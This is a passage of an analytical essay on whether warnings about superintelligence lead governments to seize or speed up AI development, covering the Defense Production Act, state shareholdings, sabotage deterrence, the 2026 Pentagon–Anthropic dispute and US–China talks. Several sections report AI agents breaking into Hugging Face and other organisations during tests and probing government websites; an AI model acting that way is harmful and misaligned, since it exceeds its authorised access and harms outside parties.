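An episode in November 2026 suggests how officials might use the Defense Production Act as a threat. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after a personal scandal, and the Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy discussed using the act to press the board to take him back. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* explains that the act doesn't let a president appoint a chief executive, but officials could have hurt Nvidia's profits by diverting its production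 to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, and Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* notes that it was unclear whether anyone passed the idea on to Nvidia. The board reinstated Huang after 11 days. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump had lobbied the board directly, so personal pressure from a president may have been enough without any statute.

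**Government shareholdings** in companies have become common under Trump. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 announced deals, worth around $30 billion, and reports that analysts consider the legal authority for many of them untested. The best known gave the government 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump said "I might" when TIME asked whether he would take similar stakes in those two companies. Such stakes bring income but little control. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that Washington had "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer", so even passive ownership seems to strain the government's expertise.

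A majority holding would give the government real control, but it would be very expensive. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke value 5% of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at about $800 billion, which implies that the six companies are worth about $16 trillion in total. A bare majority of each would therefore cost more than $8 trillion, over 250 times what the government has spent on all its deals so far. Half of OpenAI would cost $700 billion at the valuation it was seeking.

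A "golden share", which carries a veto but little or no financial value, is much cheaper. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 and can use it to block plant closures, among other things. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for golden shares in AI companies that would let governments step in when public safety is at risk. A veto over dangerous training runs would be a strong tool for restraint, but a government couldn't use it to speed up research.

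**Outright ownership** would give officials the computers, the model files and the right to dismiss managers, but staff could still quit. Journalists such as Ackerman (2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*) have called for it, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. Because of the steel case, Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law, and the US constitution would require fair compensation.

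Legal control of an AI company is of limited use if its staff won't stay, as OpenAI's board learned in November 2023. The board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on a Friday. By Monday more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A government that took over an AI company would face the same threat. The US constitution forbids forced labour, and California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Officials could offer more money, or classify the research so that anyone who left could not legally use it elsewhere. Classification might keep some researchers from leaving, but it would also discourage others from joining.

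### The Chinese state's powers

The Chinese government faces fewer legal limits. In November 2020 it halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised regulators. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name a director. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and other reports said that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Beijing can therefore make it harder for researchers to leave, at least if they plan to go abroad.

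The power to keep engineers in China does not give Chinese officials more technical knowledge or the engineers better ideas. If such restrictions become common, Chinese students who are already abroad may decide to stay there. China's best-known models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba rather than a state laboratory, which suggests that state control is not enough to build advanced AI.

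Most of the tools on both sides are better at stopping or redirecting work than at speeding it up. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a warning was less likely to do harm if officials often failed when they tried to pursue military AI but always succeeded when they tried to restrain it. A government with strong legal power over laboratories but few engineers of its own is in roughly that position.

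### Would a takeover speed AI up?

Even if a government overcame all these obstacles and took control, the argument that warnings backfire would still depend on its fourth premise, that the takeover would bring dangerous AI sooner or make it less safe.

Money is the obvious reason to expect a state project to speed up AI progress. The project would have to be much larger than the Manhattan Project, relative to the economy, to transform the funding of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project's cost at 0.4% of American GDP. The same share in 2025 would have been about $120 billion, and Microsoft and Amazon together planned to invest more than that in the same year, mostly in data centres.

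Governments may have more to offer in supplying electricity. They own land, grant permits and can build power stations that no bank would finance. According to Kim, the United States needed nitrates for explosives in the First World War but had no access to the efficient German process. President Woodrow Wilson therefore started work on a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, for an alternative process that made up for the missing know-how by using vast amounts of electricity. The dam wasn't finished until 1924, six years after the war ended, and its electricity later became useful for different purposes.

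A state could also pool the companies' computers. If four laboratories have equal numbers of chips, combining them allows one training run four times as large. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so pooling would provide a one-time gain of a little less than a year's growth. Officials could free more chips for training by shutting down products for paying customers, which most companies can't afford to do. But separate laboratories test different ideas, and a single project that chose the wrong one would have no competitor to copy.

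Finally, the government could remove legal obstacles. Under American law, a copyright owner whose work is used without permission by the government or its authorised contractor can claim compensation but can't get a court order to stop the use. A state project would therefore avoid a risk that private developers face. Courts have not halted a major American training run so far, so the time saved may be small.

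One drawback of a government takeover is that secrecy would slow the work. Richard Feynman, who supervised calculations at Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project, recalled that his young technicians finished three problems in nine months when they did not know what the calculations were for. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months. This is only his recollection, and the team improved its methods at the same time, but AI research depends at least as much on people knowing the purpose of their work. Clearances, sealed networks and a move to a guarded site would add further delays.

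A takeover would therefore probably slow AI development before speeding it up. The table shows the longest interruption that would still let the project finish sooner than it would have without a takeover, assuming that all progress stops during the changeover and then resumes at a faster rate.

| Time left at the current pace | If work is then 50% faster | If work is then twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
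| 12 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 36 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 60 months | 20 months | 30 months |

The closer superintelligence is, the less disruption a government takeover can cause and still speed up development. If officials panic and take over when they think superintelligence is a year away, they would have to complete the takeover within four to six months to save any time. A takeover that begins five years ahead could start much more clumsily and still save time. Early warnings may therefore be more dangerous than late ones in this respect, though they also leave more time for negotiation.

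The staff might also not want to go faster. An Axios article reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. These employees might welcome a government-ordered pause, but many could leave if the government ordered them to speed up, probably starting with those most worried about safety.

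### What rivals would do

Foreign governments would also have strong reasons to interfere with a state project. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a dilemma. If spies can steal the project's research, rivals keep pace and the lead disappears. If they can't, rivals who believe that superintelligence will be decisive have to consider attacking before it is finished. Tighter security makes theft harder, though even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. It also costs money, may drive away talented people and tends to concentrate the work in one place, where a single strike could destroy it.

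They see three ways around the danger and doubt all of them. Rivals might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but its data centres, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or China might not attack because it thinks it could win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down and be careful.

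Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might go ahead anyway. They imagine American leaders who are 90% confident they can control a superintelligence and think there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States doesn't. If losing to China would be as bad as losing control, such leaders would accept a 10% risk of disaster to avoid a 20% one.

An agreement changes the calculation. In one illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side will hold back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Even imperfect inspections could easily provide that much confidence. But an official who gave the lone racer 9 points instead of 2 would need to be more than 50%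 confident that the other side would hold back.

Schmidt and Wang had both publicly urged the United States to win the AI race, but they and Hendrycks reject a Manhattan Project for AI, which they call the "Monopoly" strategy. They picture officials using the Defense Production Act to send chips to a desert compound visible to satellites, with a staff that would have to include many Chinese nationals. They argue that China would not wait for the result.

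Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to keep each other in check through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a term they coined by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that saw another seeking an AI monopoly would start with spying and move on to hidden sabotage, such as corrupting training data or causing chips to fail. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power stations, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. They estimate that building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. They suggest the resulting stalemate may postpone superintelligence.

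If rivals would sabotage a state's AI project, a warning that led to a state takeover could delay AI, but it would also make war much more likely. This argument has gaps. Sabotage usually delays a program without stopping it. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran went on enriching uranium. AI developers can keep copies of their models and code, so they might recover faster than Iran did. A government would also have to notice in time that a rival was close to succeeding, and then risk retaliation from a nuclear power based on an uncertain estimate. Private laboratories are also already targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most of them, so a takeover would add to the danger mainly by showing rivals that a state wanted a monopoly on AI.

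The two papers draw opposite conclusions about treaties from similar facts. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could yet verify that they had given them up. Katzke and Futerman think that the enormous data centres that make a project easy to attack also make it easy to inspect. They admit that their argument, like the threat of sabotage, would weaken if developers learned to train superintelligence across many small sites instead.

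### Power without understanding

A government takeover could do harm without speeding up AI if officials used their authority badly. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets warned that the rockets' rubber seals might fail in cold weather, and advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and the seven people aboard died. The shuttles then stayed on the ground for 32 months, so the decision to launch did not speed up the programme. An AI project under similar pressure might skip a month of tests to meet a president's deadline, gain a month at most, and release a model that nobody knew how to control.

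Even officials who want to restrain AI need some expertise. Representative Ted Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, helped introduce the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The bill would let Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

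Officials may also depend on a company to repair the damage it has caused. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes how Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during testing. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's task force on AI, said that the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and "patch their systems". That is a sensible way to hold a company responsible. But if the government owned Anthropic and the engineers who understood its agents had left, officials would have nobody to ask for such repairs.

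The Manhattan Project handled one such danger well. Its scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk was acceptable, and Compton answered three chances in a million. The test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. The army ran the project, but the people who understood the danger could stop the work. A government that took over an AI laboratory today would get the same protection only if it kept the scientists and let them halt work they considered too dangerous.

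## Warnings and government action in 2026

The year 2026 offers more evidence than any earlier year about how officials respond to warnings that AI is both very powerful and very dangerous. In February, an AI laboratory tried to keep the right to refuse US military work it considered too dangerous. Two critics soon cited the dispute as proof that years of warnings about AI had backfired. Later in the year, AI agents attacked outside organisations, the heads of AI companies asked for a slower pace, and the American and Chinese governments set up talks.

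### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday evening to let the military use the Claude model without the company's restrictions. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth threatened either to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would oblige many other Pentagon suppliers to certify that they did not use Claude, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic adapt the model to military needs. Hegseth also raised a Pentagon claim, which Amodei denied, that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in the American raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

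The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic was the last of its peers not to supply its technology to a new internal military network. But Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems, so the Pentagon could not easily replace it.

Amodei refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He ruled out mass surveillance inside the United States because AI could combine records the government can legally buy, such as people's movements and web browsing, into a full picture of anyone's life. He did not oppose fully autonomous weapons on principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but he considered current models too unreliable to control them. He said the Pentagon had turned down his offer of joint research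 on reliability. He also called the two threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude endangered national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

On 27 February President Trump announced that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said he would challenge the designation in court and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the military had a replacement.

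The government had relied on two laws, which led to two cases, and each side won one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's summary, says a California court struck down one designation in August after finding that it broke the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant.

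Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from buying it.

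### The charge that warnings caused the dispute

On 2 March Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter Tomorrow's Mess, published an essay called "Pete Hegseth Got His Happy Meal". *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (BB, 2026) quotes it at length. Mock compares Hegseth to a six-year-old who sees McDonald's advertisements at every commercial break and is then driven past a McDonald's. The advertisements represent the warnings about AI.

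Mock blames the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which shaped Anthropic and supplied many of the best-known warnings. They spent years insisting that AI was the most consequential technology in history and that whoever controlled it would control the future. Mock argues that once politicians and journalists had largely accepted this, it was too late to say that AI was a normal technology that needed normal rules. He also thinks the people who gave the warnings expected officials to pursue their own interests sensibly, and did not allow for bad faith, impulsiveness or personal rivalries.

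Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that today's AI is overrated, endorsed the essay almost at once. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he says that he drafted a similar piece the previous summer and regrets not publishing it. He argues that the people he calls doomers, by claiming that AI would soon change the world, gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the nation's survival depended on chatbots. He attributes Hegseth's aggression only "perhaps in part" to this hype, but a few lines later he writes, much less cautiously, that governments wanted the technology so badly that they had "taken it by force".

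### What the dispute shows

Hegseth reportedly demanded to use an existing Anthropic product for any lawful purpose. His demand did not concern who owned the company or what it should build next. The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act went further, because an order to remove a model's safeguards would be binding government direction of a private laboratory, and so a limited form of state takeover. The Pentagon chose the other penalty, so it took nothing by force and gave up the best model it had.

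The Pentagon also had ordinary reasons to want Claude. It had used the model in the Maduro operation and for a good deal of office work, so officials could see its value without reading an essay about superintelligence. One person familiar with the talks thought Claude was ahead of its rivals in offensive hacking. "We need them and we need them now," a defence official told Axios before the meeting.

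Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Pentagon would make a demand like Hegseth's 90% of the time after years of warnings and 75% of the time if it had heard none. The demand is then only 1.2 times as likely if warnings influence the Pentagon as if they don't. Someone who was 50% confident that warnings influence officials in this way should become about 55% confident. The dispute would be much stronger evidence if the demand were hard to explain without the warnings.

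Hegseth's stated reason was authority. He told Amodei that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, a principle that is not specific to AI and could apply equally to a truck manufacturer. Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic* quotes his public statement, in which he accuses Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations and mentions effective altruism only to mock it. Trump called the company selfish and said it was putting American lives at risk, according to an interview transcript in The Singju Post. Neither man is known to have said that he acted because AI could decide the future of the world.

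Other observers saw a clash of personalities. jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* argues that Hegseth was saving face, and that Sam Altman got a deal because he flattered the administration while Amodei criticised it. This is also guesswork about motives, but it fits the timing of the OpenAI deal. Mock's own account partly supports this explanation, since Mock believes Hegseth acts on impulse and personal rivalry. If so, Hegseth might have picked this fight regardless of what anyone had written about AI.

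The weaker charge that warnings influenced officials indirectly, through years of news coverage, is harder to dismiss. Hegseth might have absorbed the idea that AI is decisive without reading the warnings themselves. Such influence would leave no documents, so the lack of a quotation from an official would prove little. But the same idea also reached the Pentagon from people who sell AI. Amodei opened his refusal by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and said that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. The warnings probably contributed most to the dispute by helping to inspire Anthropic's founding, since its founders left OpenAI partly over safety. The company gave the Pentagon a strong product, but one with the safeguards that Hegseth wanted to remove.

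Warnings played a clearer part once the dispute had begun. The California judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, punishing it partly for voicing its concerns in public. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the appeals court to side with the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world. This is the closest anyone has come to using AI warnings as an argument for the Pentagon's side. However, the think tank is not part of the government, intervened nine months after Hegseth made his demand, and was defending a ban on Claude, not an attempt to obtain it.

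The harm Mock and Marcus describe could also happen in a different way than they suggest. If companies learn from Anthropic's treatment that safety limits lose them military contracts, they may sell products with weaker limits. Military AI would then become less safe because the government punished a warning that no official believed.

The people Mock accuses could reply that governments usually try to ban technologies that frighten them, including many far less dangerous than superintelligence. On this view, campaigners were too subtle, and a plainer warning would have been safer. The Trump administration's record in 2026 gives this reply some support, although officials did not ban anything outright. Later events have also weakened one part of Mock's argument. He wrote that the predictions of people who warn about AI had almost always been wrong, but within five months AI agents were breaking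 into companies that nobody had told them to attack.

### The measures of June

The US government's first broad response to the risks of new AI models came in June, when Trump set up a voluntary system for the government to review them before release. Officials had considered a stricter version, but AI companies objected and persuaded them to drop it. This fits poorly with the idea that alarm makes governments seize control, since the stricter version would have given the administration a little more power over the companies.

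The export-control order against two Anthropic models the same month was harsher, but it slowed the technology's spread, which is closer to what campaigners want than to what Tomasik's friend feared.

Talk of public ownership also grew, but the politicians and executives who proposed federal shareholdings mostly discussed who should profit from AI. Spencer Ackerman instead objected to a weapon of mass destruction being in private hands. His reasoning leads directly from a warning to a state takeover, as expected under the backfire argument. So far it has persuaded commentators but not the officials who could act on it.

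### The attacks by AI agents

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, according to an investigation by METR. Anthropic then admitted that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In September OpenAI revealed that its agents had also probed US government websites.

The political response began quickly with Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act in July, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. The incidents can't explain all of the attention, because the Federal Trade Commission had reportedly begun looking into AI laboratories before OpenAI disclosed the breach. But unlike essays, the incidents gave members of Congress who distrusted all forecasts about superintelligence an actual case in which a company had lost control of its software and the software had attacked someone else.

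This weakens the first premise of the backfire argument, because officials could have learned from a warning published in May 2026 only about two months before the Hugging Face attack showed them the same thing. Warnings from earlier years may still have shaped how officials understood the attack. Campaigners had been talking about AI that escapes control for more than a decade, so when the attack happened, lawmakers already had an explanation for it and the idea of an off switch.

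The attack also demonstrated a military capability. Software that can organise hundreds of agents to break into a well-defended company would interest any intelligence service. If officials mainly respond to signs of power, they had a better reason to speed up AI in August 2026 than campaigners had ever given them. Officials' public response was mostly about oversight, but the private conclusions of intelligence agencies are unknown.

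### Calls to slow down, and Trump's answer

The year's best-known calls for a slowdown were an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and an essay by Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.

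If the backfire argument is right, this message was risky. The head of a leading American laboratory was telling his government that AI progress might soon accelerate sharply, and a president who wanted to beat China could have responded with funding and orders to speed up. Trump rejected the request but did neither. He said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and at the end of the month he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He had opposed restrictions since returning to office, so the essay didn't change his direction.

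On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. It resembles Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators but omits his proposal to coordinate the pace of AI development. The short interval suggests that the calls for a slowdown had some effect, although the summer's attacks had given the White House and the companies other reasons to look responsible.

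On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The Force's tasks are modest, although a government preparing to take over AI development might well begin by handing the subject to its top intelligence official. Those it will consult include AI companies, consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton also has to plan responses to threats that AI makes possible, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, an opinion piece that welcomes the change because Washington had done so little before.

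The Justice Department announced a matching task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says it will coordinate prosecutions, protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Attorney General Todd Blanche made the case for leaving AI in private hands, saying that "American innovators" would continue to power the technology's development, in a statement quoted by Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

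Voters may have had more influence than essayists. Trump has ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in late November he said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains the campaign as an attempt to improve AI's poor reputation, which voters had made clear in the midterm elections. Campaigners had used the word for years to describe something that might kill everyone, but Trump uses it as praise. This is a small example of an official who keeps a warning's claim about power but drops its claim about danger. Still, a president who worries that voters dislike AI has a reason to be careful with it.

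### Talks with Beijing

At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation. Those calls may have helped, but the agreement came only 13 days after Amodei's essay. Governments usually take longer than that to prepare a summit agreement, and the two leaders had already met in May.

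The two governments published nearly identical texts, but the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing was polite about the American term but did not use it in its own text, which suggests that it did not want to describe the subject as a contest over superintelligence.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the main American spokesman for the talks. He had earlier said that the real threat to AI safety was another country setting the global standard. In a November speech, he said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also said the two countries should have no illusions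 about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but does not mention military operations (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither side has described any inspections.

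If Bessent's account is right, the agreement is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It also partly resembles one of the two limits for which the Pentagon punished Anthropic nine months earlier, though a single drone strike might not count as a major operation. The similarity supports the view that Hegseth objected less to keeping humans involved than to letting a company insist on it.

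The competition continued despite the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but that they had to be careful with its bad elements. In the same speech, quoted by The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he promised to block any "globalist regulation" that might stifle AI.

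Chinese officials did not publicly treat the American warnings as evidence that the United States was close to superintelligence, or answer them with a crash programme. A headline in The Express Tribune read *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xi's speeches focused more on access to AI than on its dangers. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create new injustices. He later proposed that the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, share open-source AI. This message suits a country whose companies give away their models and cannot buy the best chips, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think about superintelligence.

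Chips again seem to have had a more visible effect than essays. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that Trump allowed Nvidia to sell them, because China was trying to build its own. If he is right, Beijing was preparing for a long rivalry in which it could not rely on American suppliers, and it would have had reason to do so even without Amodei's essay.

### Sorting the responses

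The table groups the main American measures by their effect on AI development. The last column shows whether someone who believed the backfire argument in January 2026 would have predicted each one.

| Measure | Type of response | Would the backfire argument have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for unrestricted use of Claude (February) | Pursuit, with a threat of limited takeover | Yes, though the Pentagon had other reasons |
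| Ban on Anthropic in military work (from March) | Neither pursuit nor takeover | No |
| Pentagon deal with OpenAI (February) | Pursuit | Yes, though talks had begun before the quarrel ended |
| Voluntary review of new models (June) | Weak restraint | No |
| Order against two Anthropic models (June) | Restraint and weak takeover | Only the element of control |
| Talk of federal shareholdings | Possible takeover if the holdings were large | Partly, but most supporters wanted a share of profits |
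| White House accord (September) | Weak restraint | No |
| Super Intelligence Force and Justice Department task force (October and November) | Mostly restraint, with some protection of the American lead | Mostly no |
| More money for the Genesis Mission (October) | Pursuit | Yes, but Trump began the mission in 2025 |
| Dialogue with China and the Shenzhen agreement (September to November) | Negotiation | No |
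| Tighter chip limits (November) | Slowing a rival | Partly, as a sign of racing |

The argument that warnings speed up governments' pursuit of AI fits military buying better than it fits almost anything that followed the summer's attacks. By late 2026 the US government took powerful AI seriously enough to name a task force after superintelligence, but it had not seized a laboratory, and no one has found evidence that it had started a secret project. The new safety measures were mostly voluntary, so campaigners can't claim much success either.

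Counting rows would be misleading, however, because a large military contract can change what a company builds, while an accord that nobody can enforce may change nothing. The administration also continued policies from 2025 that needed no new announcement, such as easier permits for data centres and more AI in the Pentagon. Measuring money instead of announcements would show far more pursuit than restraint. But most of this pursuit began before the warnings of 2026, under officials who thought earlier warnings were nonsense, which is a problem for the argument that warnings backfire.

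The effect of warnings in 2026 is also hard to isolate. Warnings, cyberattacks, court cases, a spy scandal at Nvidia and an election all reached the same few officials within months of each other, and there was no comparable government without these events to compare against. The warnings had also changed, because many now came from executives asking for limits on their own companies, and an official may respond differently to that than to a philosopher's essay.

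The public record could also omit the most important government response to these warnings, a secret AI project. Such a project would be hard to hide for long, but officials could conceal its early stages in an ordinary contract with a private laboratory.

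## Whether staying silent would be safer

Even if warnings do some harm, people should stop giving them only if silence would do less harm. Tomasik had to judge this fifth premise of the backfire argument before he published. He had two private conversations about whether to post his essay on LessWrong, and the general view was that he should. One reader still asked whether he had really just published an idea when it was a major open question whether to discuss it publicly.

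### Tomasik's reasons for speaking openly

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik gives several reasons for his "gut feeling" that open discussion is not too risky. One is that nobody could contain the idea, because films had already made very powerful AI familiar. But officials can overlook a familiar idea until someone tells them it matters, which is how an attention hazard works. In films the AI usually turns on everyone, so they give a general little reason to want it. Telling officials that the first country to build superintelligence could overpower the others adds something most films leave out. So this reason was weaker in 2013 than Tomasik supposed, although it has become much stronger since.

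Tomasik also argues that governments can't design inspections or limits for a technology they don't understand. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run does need to know roughly how many chips it would use and how much electricity they would draw, but she can know this without believing that AI will decide wars. Such understanding also helps only if inspection can work. Tomasik quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who thought in 2010 that international institutions couldn't verify a ban on AI weapons. The papers collected by Kreps and colleagues fifteen years later also find traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI. Narrower agreements may be more realistic. Tomasik cites Ted Greenwood's view that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles achieved more than most, though it stopped only one use of a known technology.

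He hoped that governments that considered AI decades in advance would negotiate instead of panicking, because they would have time to wait. Suppose a country does no AI research during three years of talks. If superintelligence is 30 years away, the country loses a tenth of the remaining time. If it is four years away, the country loses three-quarters, and a rival that cheats might win. In 2013 researchers also did most AI work in public, so a country that held back could still read what others had found. Neither condition held by 2026, when companies kept much of their best work secret and some of their leaders expected superintelligence within a few years. Early warning may well favour negotiation, but it is now too late to give it.

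Tomasik had also noticed that experts on military arms races rarely worry that their own publications will start one. He saw a flaw in this evidence, since analysts who think talking is dangerous would mostly keep quiet. Cold War analysts were also writing about missiles that both superpowers were already building, so their work could draw little new attention to them. Their lack of concern is weaker evidence about a technology that most officials had not yet noticed. Tomasik's friend is also no longer the only one with this worry, as some people on LessWrong later said they had held back for years because of it.

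Finally, he thought a specific danger makes a better case for cooperation than a general wish for world harmony. A government that accepts foreign inspectors gives up some secrecy, so it needs a reason to accept them. But an official can treat the same danger as a reason to race. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, warnings about an arms race did not clearly increase support for cooperation with China.

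### Governments or a dozen companies

Tomasik was less worried about attracting governments' attention because he thought a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers. The Armstrong model partly supports him, since fewer competitors usually mean less risk. But in the same model, enmity between competitors raises the risk, and the American and Chinese governments probably mind losing to each other more than OpenAI and Google do.

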